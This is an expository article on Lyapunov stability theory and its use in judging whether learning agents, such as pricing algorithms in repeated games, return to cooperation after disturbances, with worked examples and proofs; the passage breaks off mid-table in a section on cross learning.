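# Lyapunov stability and whether learning agents return to cooperation

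## What does it mean for learning agents to return to cooperation?

An equilibrium of a system that changes over time is Lyapunov stable if the system stays close to it forever after any small enough push. Asymptotic stability is a stronger property that also requires the system to return to the equilibrium. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov founded the subject with a thesis he defended in 1892. It included a method for proving stability without solving the equations of motion, by finding a quantity that keeps falling until the system is at rest. Few people used the work until engineers applied it to aerospace guidance during the Cold War.

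Agents that learn while interacting with one another also form a system that changes over time. Each agent adjusts its behaviour in response to its payoffs, which depend on the changing behaviour of the others. Pricing algorithms on a retail platform are one example. In *Agentic Markets*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) survey the mathematics of such markets and warn that an equilibrium may exist without the learners ever reaching it, since they can also cycle or behave chaotically. If the agents have reached a cooperative outcome and something then moves them away from it, do they return?

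Cooperation here means only that the agents benefit one another more than they would if each played safe or took what it could for itself. It may leave outsiders worse off. For example, two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating, but their customers pay more. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, point out that the harm from such a cartel depends on both how high the prices are and how long they last, so regulators have reason to care whether the cartel can survive disturbances.

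### Two games

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. It gives each action a probability, which may depend on past play. The joint policy is the list of all the agents' policies at a given moment. Two small games show most of what can happen to the joint policy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two agents either cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs the agent $c = 1$ and gives the other $b = 5$. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs to the agent choosing the row are:

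| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | −1 |
| Defect | 5 | 0 |

Whatever the other agent does, defecting saves 1. Yet two defectors get 0 each where two cooperators would get 4.

In the Stag Hunt, each agent hunts either stag, which takes two, or hare, which one can catch alone:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5 | −5 |
| Hare | 2 | 2 |

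In this game, an agent gains nothing by abandoning a partner who hunts stag, but hunting stag is risky. If the other agent hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag has an average payoff of $5p - 5(1-p) = 10p - 5$, which beats the safe payoff of 2 only when $p$ is above 0.7.

### Two senses of "equilibrium"

In game theory, an equilibrium usually means a Nash equilibrium, which is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. It is strict if every such change lowers that agent's payoff. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma played once, and it is strict. The Stag Hunt has two strict equilibria, one where both agents hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. It also has a third, in which each agent hunts stag with probability 0.7. The third is not strict because both actions then have an expected payoff of 2, so an agent can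 change its policy alone without lowering its payoff.

In the study of dynamical systems, an equilibrium is a rest point. For learning agents, this is a joint policy that the learning dynamics leave unchanged. The learning dynamics are the rule by which the joint policy changes as the agents learn, so the rest points depend on how the agents learn as well as on the game, while the Nash equilibria depend only on the game.

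Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how far apart the two ideas can be. Let $x$ be the probability that an agent cooperates. Under the replicator equation, a standard model in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, $x$ changes at the rate

$$\dot x = -x(1-x).$$

At $x = 1$ the rate is zero, because this learning rule cannot increase the probability of an action that has probability zero. Two agents who always cooperate therefore keep cooperating, although each could gain by defecting. Under gradient ascent, each agent instead changes its policy in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. If the other agent cooperates with probability $y$, the payoff is $5y - x$, which rises as $x$ falls, so the agent starts to defect at once. Whether mutual cooperation is a rest point of this game therefore depends on the learning rule.

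A cooperative equilibrium is a rest point at which the agents mostly cooperate and each earns more than under mutual defection or the safe alternative. Joint stag is a cooperative equilibrium under both of these learning rules. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also one under the replicator equation, but agents that start slightly away from it do not return. If both agents start at $x = 0.99$ instead of 1, $x$ falls to one half in about 4.6 units of time and continues towards zero. The definition of a rest point allows this, so stability has to be defined separately.

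*Evolutionary games on graphs* states that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator equation, and that some rest points are not Nash equilibria but all stable ones are. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) gives the same result for games between separate players, which is the case that matters here. Mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma therefore cannot be stable under this equation for any $b$ and any $c > 0$.

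### Staying near and coming back

*Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (Tan and Platzer, 2020) explains the definitions with a pendulum. A pendulum can rest hanging straight down or, in theory, balanced upright on its pivot. If the hanging pendulum is pushed lightly, it swings a little around its resting position. With friction, the swings die out and it returns to that position. The upright pendulum falls after even the slightest push.

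The light swinging is Lyapunov stability, and the dying out is attraction. A pendulum without friction has the first and lacks the second, since it swings for ever and never settles. Write $x(t)$ for the joint policy at time $t$, $x^*$ for the rest point and $\|\cdot\|$ for distance. Then $x^*$ is

- **Lyapunov stable** if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that $\|x(0) - x^*\| < \delta$ implies $\|x(t) - x^*\| < \varepsilon$ for all $t \ge 0$;
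- **attracting** if there is a $\delta > 0$ such that $\|x(0) - x^*\| < \delta$ implies $x(t) \to x^*$ as $t \to \infty$;
- **asymptotically stable** if it is both Lyapunov stable and attracting;
- **exponentially stable** if there are positive constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ such that $\|x(0) - x^*\| < \delta$ implies $\|x(t) - x^*\| \le \alpha \|x(0) - x^*\| e^{-\beta t}$ for all $t \ge 0$.

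The order of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in the first definition matters. To show stability, we must take every tolerance $\varepsilon$, however small, and then find a size of push, $\delta$, that never takes the system outside that tolerance.

Exponential stability is the most useful of these in practice because it puts a limit on the time. Asymptotic stability promises that the agents come back eventually, and "eventually" might be longer than anybody runs them. For a simplified pendulum with its constants set to 1, Tan and Platzer derive a bound with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1/4$. After 12 units of time, then, the pendulum is certain to be within about a tenth of its original displacement. (The simplification is accurate only for small angles.)

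All of these properties are local, meaning they guarantee that pushes up to some size are harmless, but that size could be tiny. Which pushes the system recovers from depends on the rest point's basin of attraction, the set of all starting points from which the system converges to it. In the Stag Hunt under the replicator equation, if both agents always hunt stag with the same probability, they converge to joint stag from any probability above 0.7 and to joint hare from any probability below it. They therefore return to joint stag after a push from 1 to 0.75 but not after a push from 1 to 0.65, even though joint stag is asymptotically stable in both cases. At exactly 0.7 the agents stay put, but even the smallest push sends them toward joint stag or joint hare, so this third Nash equilibrium is unstable.

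It may seem that a rest point to which everything nearby converges must be stable as well. *M5470 M2 practice*, a practice exam from the University of Utah, has a counterexample. Reduced to its essentials, it is a point moving round a circle at speed

$$\dot\theta = 1 - \cos\theta .$$

The speed is zero at angle 0 and positive everywhere else, so 0 is the only rest point and the motion is always forwards. If the point is pushed back slightly, it moves forward to approach 0 again, but if it is pushed forward slightly, it has to travel all the way around the circle to approach 0 from behind. Every starting point converges to 0, so 0 is attracting. But 0 is not Lyapunov stable, because any forward push, however small, sends the point far from 0 before it returns.

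A smaller push delays the trip around the circle but doesn't prevent it. From an angle of 0.01 radians, the point takes about 200 units of time to reach the far side, and from 0.001 radians, about 2,000. If angle 0 stood for mutual cooperation and the far side for mutual defection, a slight disturbance would lead to a long quiet spell, then a collapse, then a recovery. Someone who checked only the final state would correctly report that cooperation had been restored but miss the collapse. Asymptotic stability rules out such collapses because it requires agents that start near cooperation to stay near it as well as return to it.

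### What does the pushing

The definitions above exactly fit one kind of perturbation, a one-off displacement of the joint policy. A batch of misleading data, or an engineer resetting one of the agents, could move the joint policy away from the rest point. After that, only the learning dynamics change it.

Often the disturbances never stop, because many algorithms explore. They deliberately try actions that do not currently look best, and each trial can shift what the agents have learned. Meylahn and Schäfer study this persistent noise in pairs of Q-learners playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The Q-learners in this study remember the previous round and explore at a constant rate. They keep moving from one joint policy to another, so Meylahn and Schäfer ask what fraction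 of the time they cooperate rather than whether they converge to cooperation. The agents can still stay at an equilibrium for a while. On Meylahn and Schäfer's account, how long they stay depends mostly on the gap between the estimates for the better and the worse action, because a run of bad luck can reverse a small gap more easily.

A change in the payoffs or in the learning rule is different again, because it can alter the rest point itself or its stability. If the price of hare goes up so that a hare is worth 6, joint stag is no longer a Nash equilibrium, and its stability at the old price is of no help. The learning rule can have as large an effect with the payoffs untouched. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives a stability condition for a Q-learner that plays against a copy of itself and picks an action at random a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. When both copies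 prefer stag, each actually hunts it with probability $1 - \varepsilon/2$. With the Stag Hunt payoffs above, the advantage of stag over hare is then

$$3\left(1 - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right) - 7 \cdot \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = 3 - 5\varepsilon ,$$

and joint stag is locally stable only while this is positive, that is, for $\varepsilon$ below 0.6. At 0.6 the partner turns up for the stag 70% of the time, the same threshold as before. Joint hare passes the corresponding test at every exploration rate. More exploration need not be bad for stability, however. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), an equilibrium at which every action keeps some probability is exponentially stable exactly when exploration is strong enough to outweigh the feedback between the agents' value estimates.

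### Return within play and return in learning

"Going back to cooperation" can also refer to either return within play or return in learning. Suppose two agents have been cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one of them defects once, and a few rounds later both are cooperating again. Their policies may not have changed. A policy that depends on past play can specify what to do after a defection, and the agents may simply have followed their policies. This is return within play. In return in learning, the policies themselves move away from cooperation, and further learning brings them back.

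The generous tit-for-tat policy is very good at the first. It always cooperates after the other agent cooperates, and after a defection it cooperates with a fixed probability, here $1 - c/b = 0.8$. When one of two such agents defects by mistake, both cooperate in the next round with probability 0.8, and the chance that they have not returned to mutual cooperation after three rounds is less than 1%.

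*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 agents that learn by gradient ascent. Each agent cooperates with probability $p$ after the other agent cooperated and with probability $q$ after the other agent defected. If all the agents learn at the same rate, the population ends up defecting unconditionally. If their learning rates differ enough, the population approaches generous tit-for-tat. Cooperation can also recover from a perturbation when the rates vary, but Wolfe and Plotkin prove that it cannot when the rates are uniform.

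The gradient formula shows why cooperation can collapse, at least in the simplest case, where everyone has the same policy. An agent that cooperates a little more incurs a cost $c$ for each extra act of cooperation and gets back $b(p - q)$, because $p - q$ measures how strongly the others respond to it. At generous tit-for-tat, with $p = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, the return is $5 \times 0.2 = 1$, which equals the cost, so no agent has a reason to change and the population is at rest. If everyone's $p$ drops to 0.95, the return falls to $5 \times 0.15 = 0.75$ while the cost remains 1, so every agent learns to cooperate less. At first $p$ falls about sixteen times as fast as $q$, which makes the agents even less responsive, and the population ends in defection even though its agents initially forgave four defections out of five. When learning rates differ, the slow learners keep a high $p$ for longer,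 which preserves cooperation in the simulations.

Conversely, learning can restore agents' policies even when those policies do not return play to cooperation. Grim trigger, one of the policies that Meylahn and Schäfer analyse, cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the previous round. After a single mistake, two grim-trigger agents defect until they both cooperate by accident in the same round, so play practically never returns to cooperation. The policies themselves can still be quite robust. Where grim trigger is a strict Nash equilibrium, a small error in an agent's value estimates does not change which action it ranks first, and further learning corrects the error on average.

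An experimenter might freeze two trained pricing algorithms, force one to cut its price, and see prices climb back. This shows how the algorithms' current policies respond to a price cut, but not what would happen to those policies if learning resumed and something disturbed them. To test that, the experimenter has to displace the policies, or the estimates behind them, and let the agents learn. Even the result with frozen policies needs careful interpretation. Meylahn and Schäfer cite critics who suspect that the punishment and forgiveness seen in pricing simulations are by-products of the learning process.

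For some recent agents, we have to decide where play stops and learning begins. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) train sequence models, the kind of network behind language models, against a varied set of partners. The trained agents infer who their partner is during an episode and adapt, so in effect they run a learning algorithm inside play, on a much faster timescale than training. Such an agent's policy is best understood as the mapping from everything it has seen in the episode to its next action. Adapting to a partner mid-episode is therefore part of play, even though it looks like learning, and return in learning concerns only what further training does to that mapping.

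## How does a Lyapunov function prove that a system returns?

To check asymptotic stability from its definition, we would have to follow every path that starts near the rest point, for all future time. Formulas for the paths rarely exist, and a simulation can cover only a finite time. Hatvani (2019), in *Aleksandr Lyapunov, the man who created the modern theory of stability*, gives this infinite horizon as the main reason stability problems are hard. Lyapunov got around it with an idea from mechanics. Joseph-Louis Lagrange had stated that a mechanical system that conserves energy is stable at a position where its potential energy has a minimum, but he could prove only a special case. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet later found a short general proof based on the conservation of energy. Lyapunov realised that Dirichlet's proof hardly depends on mechanics and works for any differential equation,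 provided someone can find a quantity that behaves as energy does.

In 1882 Lyapunov's teacher Pafnuty Chebyshev gave him a problem about the shapes that a rotating liquid can take. After several failed attempts, Lyapunov asked instead whether the known shapes were stable, and this became his master's thesis. He presented the general theory in his doctoral thesis of 1892. A French translation, which he revised himself, appeared in 1907, according to Loria and Panteley (2017) in *Stability, as told by its developers*. They complain that later authors muddled the basic concepts, partly by citing one another instead of the originals. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, describes a rush of English translations from Russian after 1957, some of them apparently hasty work by British and American government departments.

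### The conditions and the proof

Write the system as $\dot x = f(x)$, with a rest point at $x^*$. A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns a single number to each state, and on some region around $x^*$ it has to meet three conditions:

- $V$ is continuously differentiable and $V(x^*) = 0$;
- $V(x) > 0$ at every other point of the region;
- $V$ never rises along a path, that is, $\dot V(x) = \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) \le 0$.

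The formula in the third condition makes the method practical. It gives the rate at which $V$ changes as the system passes through $x$, using only the slope of $V$ and the right-hand side of the equation, so there is no need to know the rest of the path.

If all three conditions hold, $x^*$ is Lyapunov stable. If $\dot V$ is also strictly negative everywhere in the region except at $x^*$, then $x^*$ is asymptotically stable.

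Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese give the full proof in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. Take any tolerance $\varepsilon$ small enough that the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x^*$ lies inside the region. On the surface of this ball $V$ is positive, so it has a smallest value there, $m > 0$. Since $V$ is continuous and equals zero at $x^*$, there is a smaller ball, of radius $\delta$, inside which $V$ is below $m$. A path that starts in the smaller ball starts with $V < m$, and $V$ never rises along it. To leave the larger ball, the path would have to cross its surface, where $V$ is at least $m$. The path therefore stays inside forever, as Lyapunov stability requires.

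A sublevel set is the set of points where $V \le c$. The proof is essentially that a path can enter a small sublevel set around $x^*$ but cannot leave it.

For convergence, suppose $\dot V$ is strictly negative away from $x^*$. Then $V$ keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit. If the limit were positive, the path would stay at least some fixed distance from $x^*$. Between that distance and $\varepsilon$, $\dot V$ has a largest value $-\gamma < 0$, so $V$ would fall by at least $\gamma$ per unit of time and eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and since $x^*$ is the only point within $\varepsilon$ of $x^*$ where $V = 0$, the path converges to $x^*$.

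This argument doesn't bound how long the return takes. If $\dot V \le -aV$ for some $a > 0$, so that $V$ falls at a rate at least proportional to its size, then $V$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-at}$. *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake's MIT course notes (2024), gives this as the condition for exponential stability. Strictly, $V$ must also lie between two positive multiples of the squared distance to $x^*$, a requirement that Kellett includes. The distance then shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $e^{-at/2}$.

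### What fails when a condition is missing

Each condition rules out a kind of false proof. In the system $\dot x = x$, for example, any push away from the rest point $x = 0$ grows exponentially. The function $V = -x^2$ still falls along every path, since $\dot V = -2x^2$, but it is highest at the rest point instead of lowest, so the system moves away from rest as $V$ falls.

A subtler failure occurs when $V$ is zero in some direction. For example, if $\dot x = -x$ and $\dot y = y$, then $V = x^2$ is never negative and never rises, yet any nonzero $y$ grows without bound. If $x$ and $y$ were two agents' distances from cooperation, $V$ would track only the agent that returns.

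Without continuity, an unstable system can meet the other conditions. For $\dot x = x$ again, set $V(0) = 0$ and $V(x) = 1/|x|$ elsewhere. This function is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and strictly decreasing along every path that leaves. But it jumps at the rest point, so $V$ is not small in any ball around 0, and the trapping argument cannot begin.

If the rule of motion changes over time, $V$ can keep falling without the system returning to its rest point. Many learning agents have such a rule because they learn more slowly as they get older. Take $\dot x = -x/(1+t)^2$ and $V = x^2/2$. Then $\dot V = -x^2/(1+t)^2$, which is negative whenever $x \neq 0$, but $x$ settles at about 37% of its starting value because the learning rate shrinks too quickly for $x$ to approach zero. For such systems, Kellett's version of the theorem requires $V to fall at a rate that depends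 only on the distance from the rest point, not on time. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With $1/(1+t)$ in place of $1/(1+t)^2$, the rate also fades, but slowly enough for $x$ to reach zero in the limit.

### How large a push is safe?

Tedrake uses the system $\dot x = -x + x^3$ to show how the method measures a basin of attraction. It has rest points at 0, 1 and −1. With $V = x^2/2$,

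$$\dot V = x(-x + x^3) = -x^2(1 - x^2),$$

which is negative for $0 < |x| < 1$ and positive for $|x| > 1$. Every sublevel set with $c < 1/2$ is an interval around 0 inside $(-1, 1)$. A path that starts in one of these intervals cannot leave it, and $V$ falls until the path reaches 0 in the limit. So every start between −1 and 1 returns. Here the certificate covers the whole basin, since 1 and −1 are themselves rest points and anything beyond them escapes. From $x = 1.1$ the system reaches infinity in under one unit of time.

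The same calculation shows how slowly the system recovers from a push that almost takes it out of the basin. As long as $|x| \le 0.5$, $\dot V \le -1.5V$, so $|x|$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-0.75t}$. For $|x| \le 0.9$, the guaranteed rate drops from 0.75 to 0.19.

In general, a bounded sublevel set on which $\dot V$ is negative everywhere except at $x^*$ lies inside the basin. Bichler and colleagues warn against choosing $c$ too large, because the set may then contain points where $V$ rises. For example, if we replace $x^3$ by $x^2$, the system becomes $\dot x = -x + x^2$, and every start below 1 returns to 0, including −50. With $V = x^2/2$, however, the sublevel set that contains −50 also contains 50, where $V$ rises, so this function still certifies only the interval from −1 to 1. If we keep $x^2/2$ for positive $x$ but use $x^2/20{,}000$ for negative $x$, the certified interval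 runs from −100 to 1. The basin depends only on the system, but the estimate also depends on the choice of $V$, so a start outside the estimate may still return.

One Lyapunov function can also prove that every system in a family returns, which is useful when nobody knows the payoffs or learning rates exactly. Tedrake considers $\dot x = -x + \alpha x^3$ with $\alpha$ unknown but between 3/4 and 3/2. The function $x^2/2$ falls for every such $\alpha$ as long as $0 < |x| < \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$, so the system returns to 0 after any push smaller than that.

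A rest point is globally asymptotically stable if it is asymptotically stable and its basin is the entire space. To prove this, $V$ must be positive and strictly falling everywhere except at the rest point, and it must also grow without limit as the state moves off to infinity. The last requirement is easy to overlook. Take

$$\dot x = -x + x(1+x^2)y^2, \qquad \dot y = -y, \qquad V = \frac{x^2}{1+x^2} + y^2 .$$

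Here $\dot V = -\dfrac{2x^2}{(1+x^2)^2} - \dfrac{2y^2}{1+x^2}$, which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But from $x = y = 2$ the system escapes to infinity after about 0.03 units of time, while $V$ falls from 4.80 to about 4.77. The first term of $V$ stays below 1 for every $x$, so $x$ can grow without limit even as $V$ falls.

Probabilities cannot grow without bound, so the usual obstacle to global stability in games is a second rest point. A system that starts at the second rest point stays there and never reaches the first. In the Stag Hunt, joint stag and joint hare are both rest points, so no Lyapunov function can show that agents return to joint stag from every starting point. The most we can ask for is a good estimate of joint stag's basin of attraction.

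### When V falls only some of the time

Many natural choices of $V$ fail to fall strictly. A mass on a spring shows what can still follow. Let $x$ be its displacement and $v$ its velocity, with

$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = -x - bv,$$

where $b \ge 0$ is the friction. The energy $V = (x^2 + v^2)/2$ changes at the rate $\dot V = -bv^2$.

Without friction, $\dot V$ is zero everywhere, and the state moves around a circle in the plane of $x$ and $v$ forever. As with the frictionless pendulum, the rest point is Lyapunov stable but not attracting.

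With friction, say $b = 1$, the mass comes to rest, but the theorem above does not prove it. The rate $\dot V = -v^2$ is zero whenever $v = 0$, which happens for an instant each time the mass reverses direction. So $\dot V$ is not strictly negative everywhere away from the rest point, and the theorem gives only Lyapunov stability.

LaSalle's invariance principle can prove convergence even when $\dot V$ is zero at some states other than the rest point. If a path stays in a closed and bounded set that no path leaves, and $\dot V \le 0$ throughout this set, then the path approaches the largest invariant set on which $\dot V = 0$, where "invariant" means that a system starting in the set stays in it. For the spring, $\dot V = 0$ on the line $v = 0$. But on that line $\dot v = -x$, so the mass starts to move again at once unless $x$ is zero. The largest invariant set on the line is therefore the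 rest point alone, and every path converges to it.

The principle holds because $V$ must approach a limit along the path. If the path keeps returning arbitrarily close to a point, $V$ at that point equals the limit. A system started at one of these points stays among them, so $V$ is constant and $\dot V = 0$ along its whole path.

Evgenii Barbashin and Nikolai Krasovskii published a special case of LaSalle's invariance principle in 1952, and Krasovskii and Joseph LaSalle each published the general result around 1960. LaSalle's *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability* (1968) then gave a unified account of Lyapunov's stability and instability theorems and their extensions. The condition that the path stays in a bounded set often needs no separate proof, because a sublevel set of $V$ can serve as the bounded set. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026)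 uses this approach in a computer-checked proof, which formalises LaSalle's principle and confines the solutions to compact sublevel sets.

LaSalle's principle doesn't give a rate of convergence, and the invariant set may include states other than the desired one. For a pendulum with friction, the set contains both the upright and hanging positions, so the principle alone shows only that the pendulum ends at one of them. In Tedrake's example of a controller that swings a pole upright on a moving cart, the system converges to an orbit that passes near the upright position, and a second controller has to take over to hold the pole there. A similar proof about learning agents could show that their behavior settles without showing that it settles on cooperation.

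Sometimes a better $V$ makes the principle unnecessary. Dahleh and colleagues give a second function for the damped pendulum that falls strictly near the hanging position. For the spring with $b = 1$ it takes the form

$$V = x^2 + \tfrac12 (x+v)^2 + \tfrac12 v^2, \qquad \dot V = -(x^2 + v^2).$$

This function also gives a rate, because it implies that the distance from rest is at most a constant times $e^{-0.27t}$. Energy was the natural function to try, but the pauses in its decrease came from that choice and had nothing to do with whether the mass would stop.

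### Linearising near the rest point

Lyapunov's other method, the first or indirect method, replaces the system near the rest point with its best linear approximation. The matrix of this approximation is the Jacobian, $J$, which records how each component of $f$ responds to a small change in each component of $x$. A small displacement $z$ from the rest point then changes at approximately the rate $\dot z = Jz$, and the eigenvalues of $J$ determine what happens:

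- if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the rest point is exponentially stable;
- if any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the rest point is unstable;
- if the largest real part is exactly zero, the linear approximation does not settle the question.

For the damped spring the eigenvalues are $-\tfrac12 \pm 0.87i$. The imaginary part makes the spring swing, and the real part makes the displacement die out as $e^{-t/2}$. This decay rate of 0.5 is faster than the 0.27 that the Lyapunov function guaranteed. In general, the eigenvalue with the real part closest to zero sets the eventual speed of return.

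The two methods meet in a piece of algebra from the 1892 thesis. For a linear system $\dot z = Az$, choose any symmetric positive definite matrix $Q$ and look for another one, $P$, that solves

$$A^{\mathsf T} P + PA = -Q .$$

A solution exists exactly when the system is asymptotically stable. In that case, $V = z^{\mathsf T} P z$ is a Lyapunov function, with $\dot V = -z^{\mathsf T} Q z$. Setting $Q$ to the identity matrix gives the second function for the spring. The same $V$ works for the original nonlinear system close to the rest point, because the terms that the approximation leaves out are too small there to reverse the sign of $\dot V$.

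Eigenvalues carry no information about the size of the basin. The systems $\dot x = -x + x^3$ and $\dot x = -x + 100x^3$ both have the eigenvalue −1 at zero, but the first recovers from pushes up to 1 and the second only from pushes up to 0.1. Nor do they describe what happens soon after the push. Let $x$ and $y$ be two agents' deviations from their equilibrium policies, with

$$\dot x = -x + 10y, \qquad \dot y = -y .$$

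Both eigenvalues are −1. If a disturbance displaces only the second agent, by 1, the first reacts so strongly that the joint deviation grows to about 3.7 before it dies away. In a nonlinear system, this growth could carry the agents out of the basin of attraction even after a small disturbance.

This example also shows that failing to find a Lyapunov function doesn't prove a system is unstable. The obvious candidate, $x^2 + y^2$, rises when $x = y = 1$, but $V = x^2 + 100y^2$ falls everywhere except at the rest point.

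The case of a zero real part matters in practice because it arises when learners circle an equilibrium, as the frictionless spring does. According to Hatvani, people had long judged stability by dropping the nonlinear terms, and Lyapunov showed that this can give false results in such critical cases. For example, $\dot x = -x^3$ and $\dot x = x^3$ both have the linear approximation $\dot x = 0$. With $V = x^2/2$, $\dot V$ is $-x^4$ for the first and $x^4$ for the second, so the first is asymptotically stable and the second is unstable.

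Even in the stable case, the return is very slow. A push of 0.1 takes 150 units of time to halve, and a push of 0.01 takes 15,000. The same system shows why Kellett's supplement to the exponential condition matters. The function $V = e^{-1/x^2}$, with $V(0) = 0$, satisfies $\dot V = -2V$, so it shrinks exponentially even though $x$ shrinks very slowly. $V$ is so flat near zero that no positive multiple of $x^2$ lies below it.

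### Systems that move in steps

Learning algorithms update in discrete steps, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k)$. The theory carries over if we replace $\dot V$ by $V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{present state})$, as Dahleh and colleagues explain, and here $V$ only needs to be continuous. The trapping argument needs some extra care because a step can jump over a boundary that a continuous path would have to cross. The eigenvalue test now requires all eigenvalues to have absolute value below 1.

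Large steps can make a system unstable. If $x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta x_k$, with step size $\eta$, then $V = x^2$ changes by $\left((1-\eta)^2 - 1\right)x^2$ at each step, which is negative only for $\eta$ between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than it started, so $V$ grows.

The errors from updating in discrete steps can destabilize a system that is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. If we update the frictionless spring in steps of size $\eta$, its energy grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$ at each step. With $\eta = 0.1$ the energy doubles in about 70 steps, although in continuous time it would stay constant. The damped spring with $b = 1$ stays stable for every step size below 1, because asymptotic stability leaves room for small errors of this sort.

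### Proving that a system does not return

Failing to find a Lyapunov function does not prove that an equilibrium is unstable, so instability needs its own proof. Lyapunov (spelled Liapounoff in French) observed in *Sur l'instabilité de l'équilibre dans certains cas* (1897) that people often called equilibria unstable when potential energy was not at a minimum, though nobody had proved this in general.

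His first instability theorem uses a function that is positive all around the rest point and rises along every path. Instability requires less, because a rest point is unstable if some paths starting arbitrarily close to it lead away. Nikolai Chetaev's later theorem requires only a region that reaches right up to the rest point, with $V > 0$ and $\dot V > 0$ inside it and $V = 0$ on its border near the rest point. A path that starts in the region cannot leave through that border, because $V$ is positive at the start and only rises. $V$ also cannot rise forever while the path stays close to the rest point, because $V$ is bounded there, so the path has to move away, however near it began.

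Chetaev's test proves that 0 is unstable for a point moving round a circle at speed $\dot\theta = 1 - \cos\theta$, even though every start converges to 0. The eigenvalues don't settle whether 0 is stable, because the Jacobian there is zero. But $V = \theta$ is positive and increasing just ahead of the rest point, which is enough to prove instability. Likewise, $V = 1 - x$ proves that mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is unstable under the replicator equation.

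### Why a Lyapunov function must exist

If a rest point is asymptotically stable, must there be a Lyapunov function that proves it? The theorems that answer this are the converse theorems, and Kellett traces how mathematicians proved them for ever weaker hypotheses:

- Lyapunov himself settled the linear case with the matrix equation above.
- José Luis Massera proved in 1949 that if $f$ is continuously differentiable and does not depend on time, or depends on it periodically, an asymptotically stable rest point has a continuously differentiable Lyapunov function.
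- In the mid-1950s Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil showed, almost simultaneously, that continuity of $f$ is enough and that $V$ can be infinitely differentiable. If $f$ varies with time, the asymptotic stability must be uniform, meaning that the guarantee of return does not weaken with a later start. Kurzweil did not even need each start to have a unique path.

The converse is weaker for plain Lyapunov stability. A stable system has a Lyapunov function that proves its stability, but the function may have to depend on time even when the system does not. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (Ames, Moeller and Tabuada, 2025) extends the equivalence between stability and the existence of a Lyapunov function to an abstract setting that covers many kinds of system.

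Massera's construction shows why these theorems are of little help to someone who needs an actual formula. From each starting point, follow the path to the rest point and add up some increasing function of the distance along the way. The total falls as the system moves, because the part of the path still to come gets shorter. For $\dot x = -x + x^3$, adding up twice the squared distance gives

$$W(x) = \int_0^\infty 2\,x(t)^2\,dt = -\ln(1 - x^2), \qquad \dot W = -2x^2 .$$

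This function grows to infinity at 1 and −1, the edges of the basin. Vladimir Zubov's method rescales such a function so that it equals 1 at the edge. Here the rescaled function is $1 - e^{-W} = x^2$, twice the function that Tedrake used, which is why Tedrake's function gave the exact basin. But we had to know the paths to calculate the integral, and a Lyapunov function is meant to make that unnecessary. Zubov's method replaces the integral with a partial differential equation, which *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (2022) describes as impractical without a model of the system.

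If a rest point is asymptotically stable, a Lyapunov function $V$ exists around it, and its existence shows that the system tolerates small permanent errors in its dynamics, even if nobody can write $V$ down. On the border of a small sublevel set of $V$, $V$ falls at no less than some minimum rate. A small enough error cannot make it rise there, so a system that starts in the set stays in it. Tedrake's example adds an unknown constant between −1/4 and 1/4 to the system $\dot x = -x + x^3$. The rest point may no longer be at 0, but $V = x^2/2$ still falls on the border of the set $V \le 1/3$, so a system that starts with $|x|$ below 0.81 stays in the set. Similarly, if a cooperative equilibrium is asymptotically stable, a slight and lasting bias in how the agents learn may shift where they settle, but agents that start close enough to the equilibrium will stay near it.

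## How is a learning rule turned into a system that can be analysed?

Lyapunov's method requires a rule that determines how the joint policy changes from its current value. Learning agents rarely have one, because each update depends on which actions the agents happened to pick, so two runs from the same joint policy soon differ. The usual remedy is to calculate the average update, write it as a differential equation, and then examine how closely the real algorithm follows that equation.

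### From a random update to an equation

Cross learning is one of the simplest reinforcement learning rules. An agent picks an action, which had probability $x$, and receives a payoff $r \ge 0$. It then raises the probability of that action by $\theta(1-x)r$ and cuts the probability of every other action by the fraction $\theta r$, where $\theta$ is the step size.

To use the rule in the Stag Hunt we have to add 5 to every payoff, so that none is negative. Hunting stag then pays 10 or 0, and hunting hare pays 7. As Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, point out, adding a constant changes neither the Nash equilibria nor the equation we are about to derive. Suppose both agents hunt stag with probability 0.9 and $\theta = 0.01$. One round changes an agent's stag probability as follows:

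| What happens | Chance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 81% | +0.010 |
| The agent hunts stag alone | 9% | 0 |
| The agent hunts hare | 10% | −0.063 |

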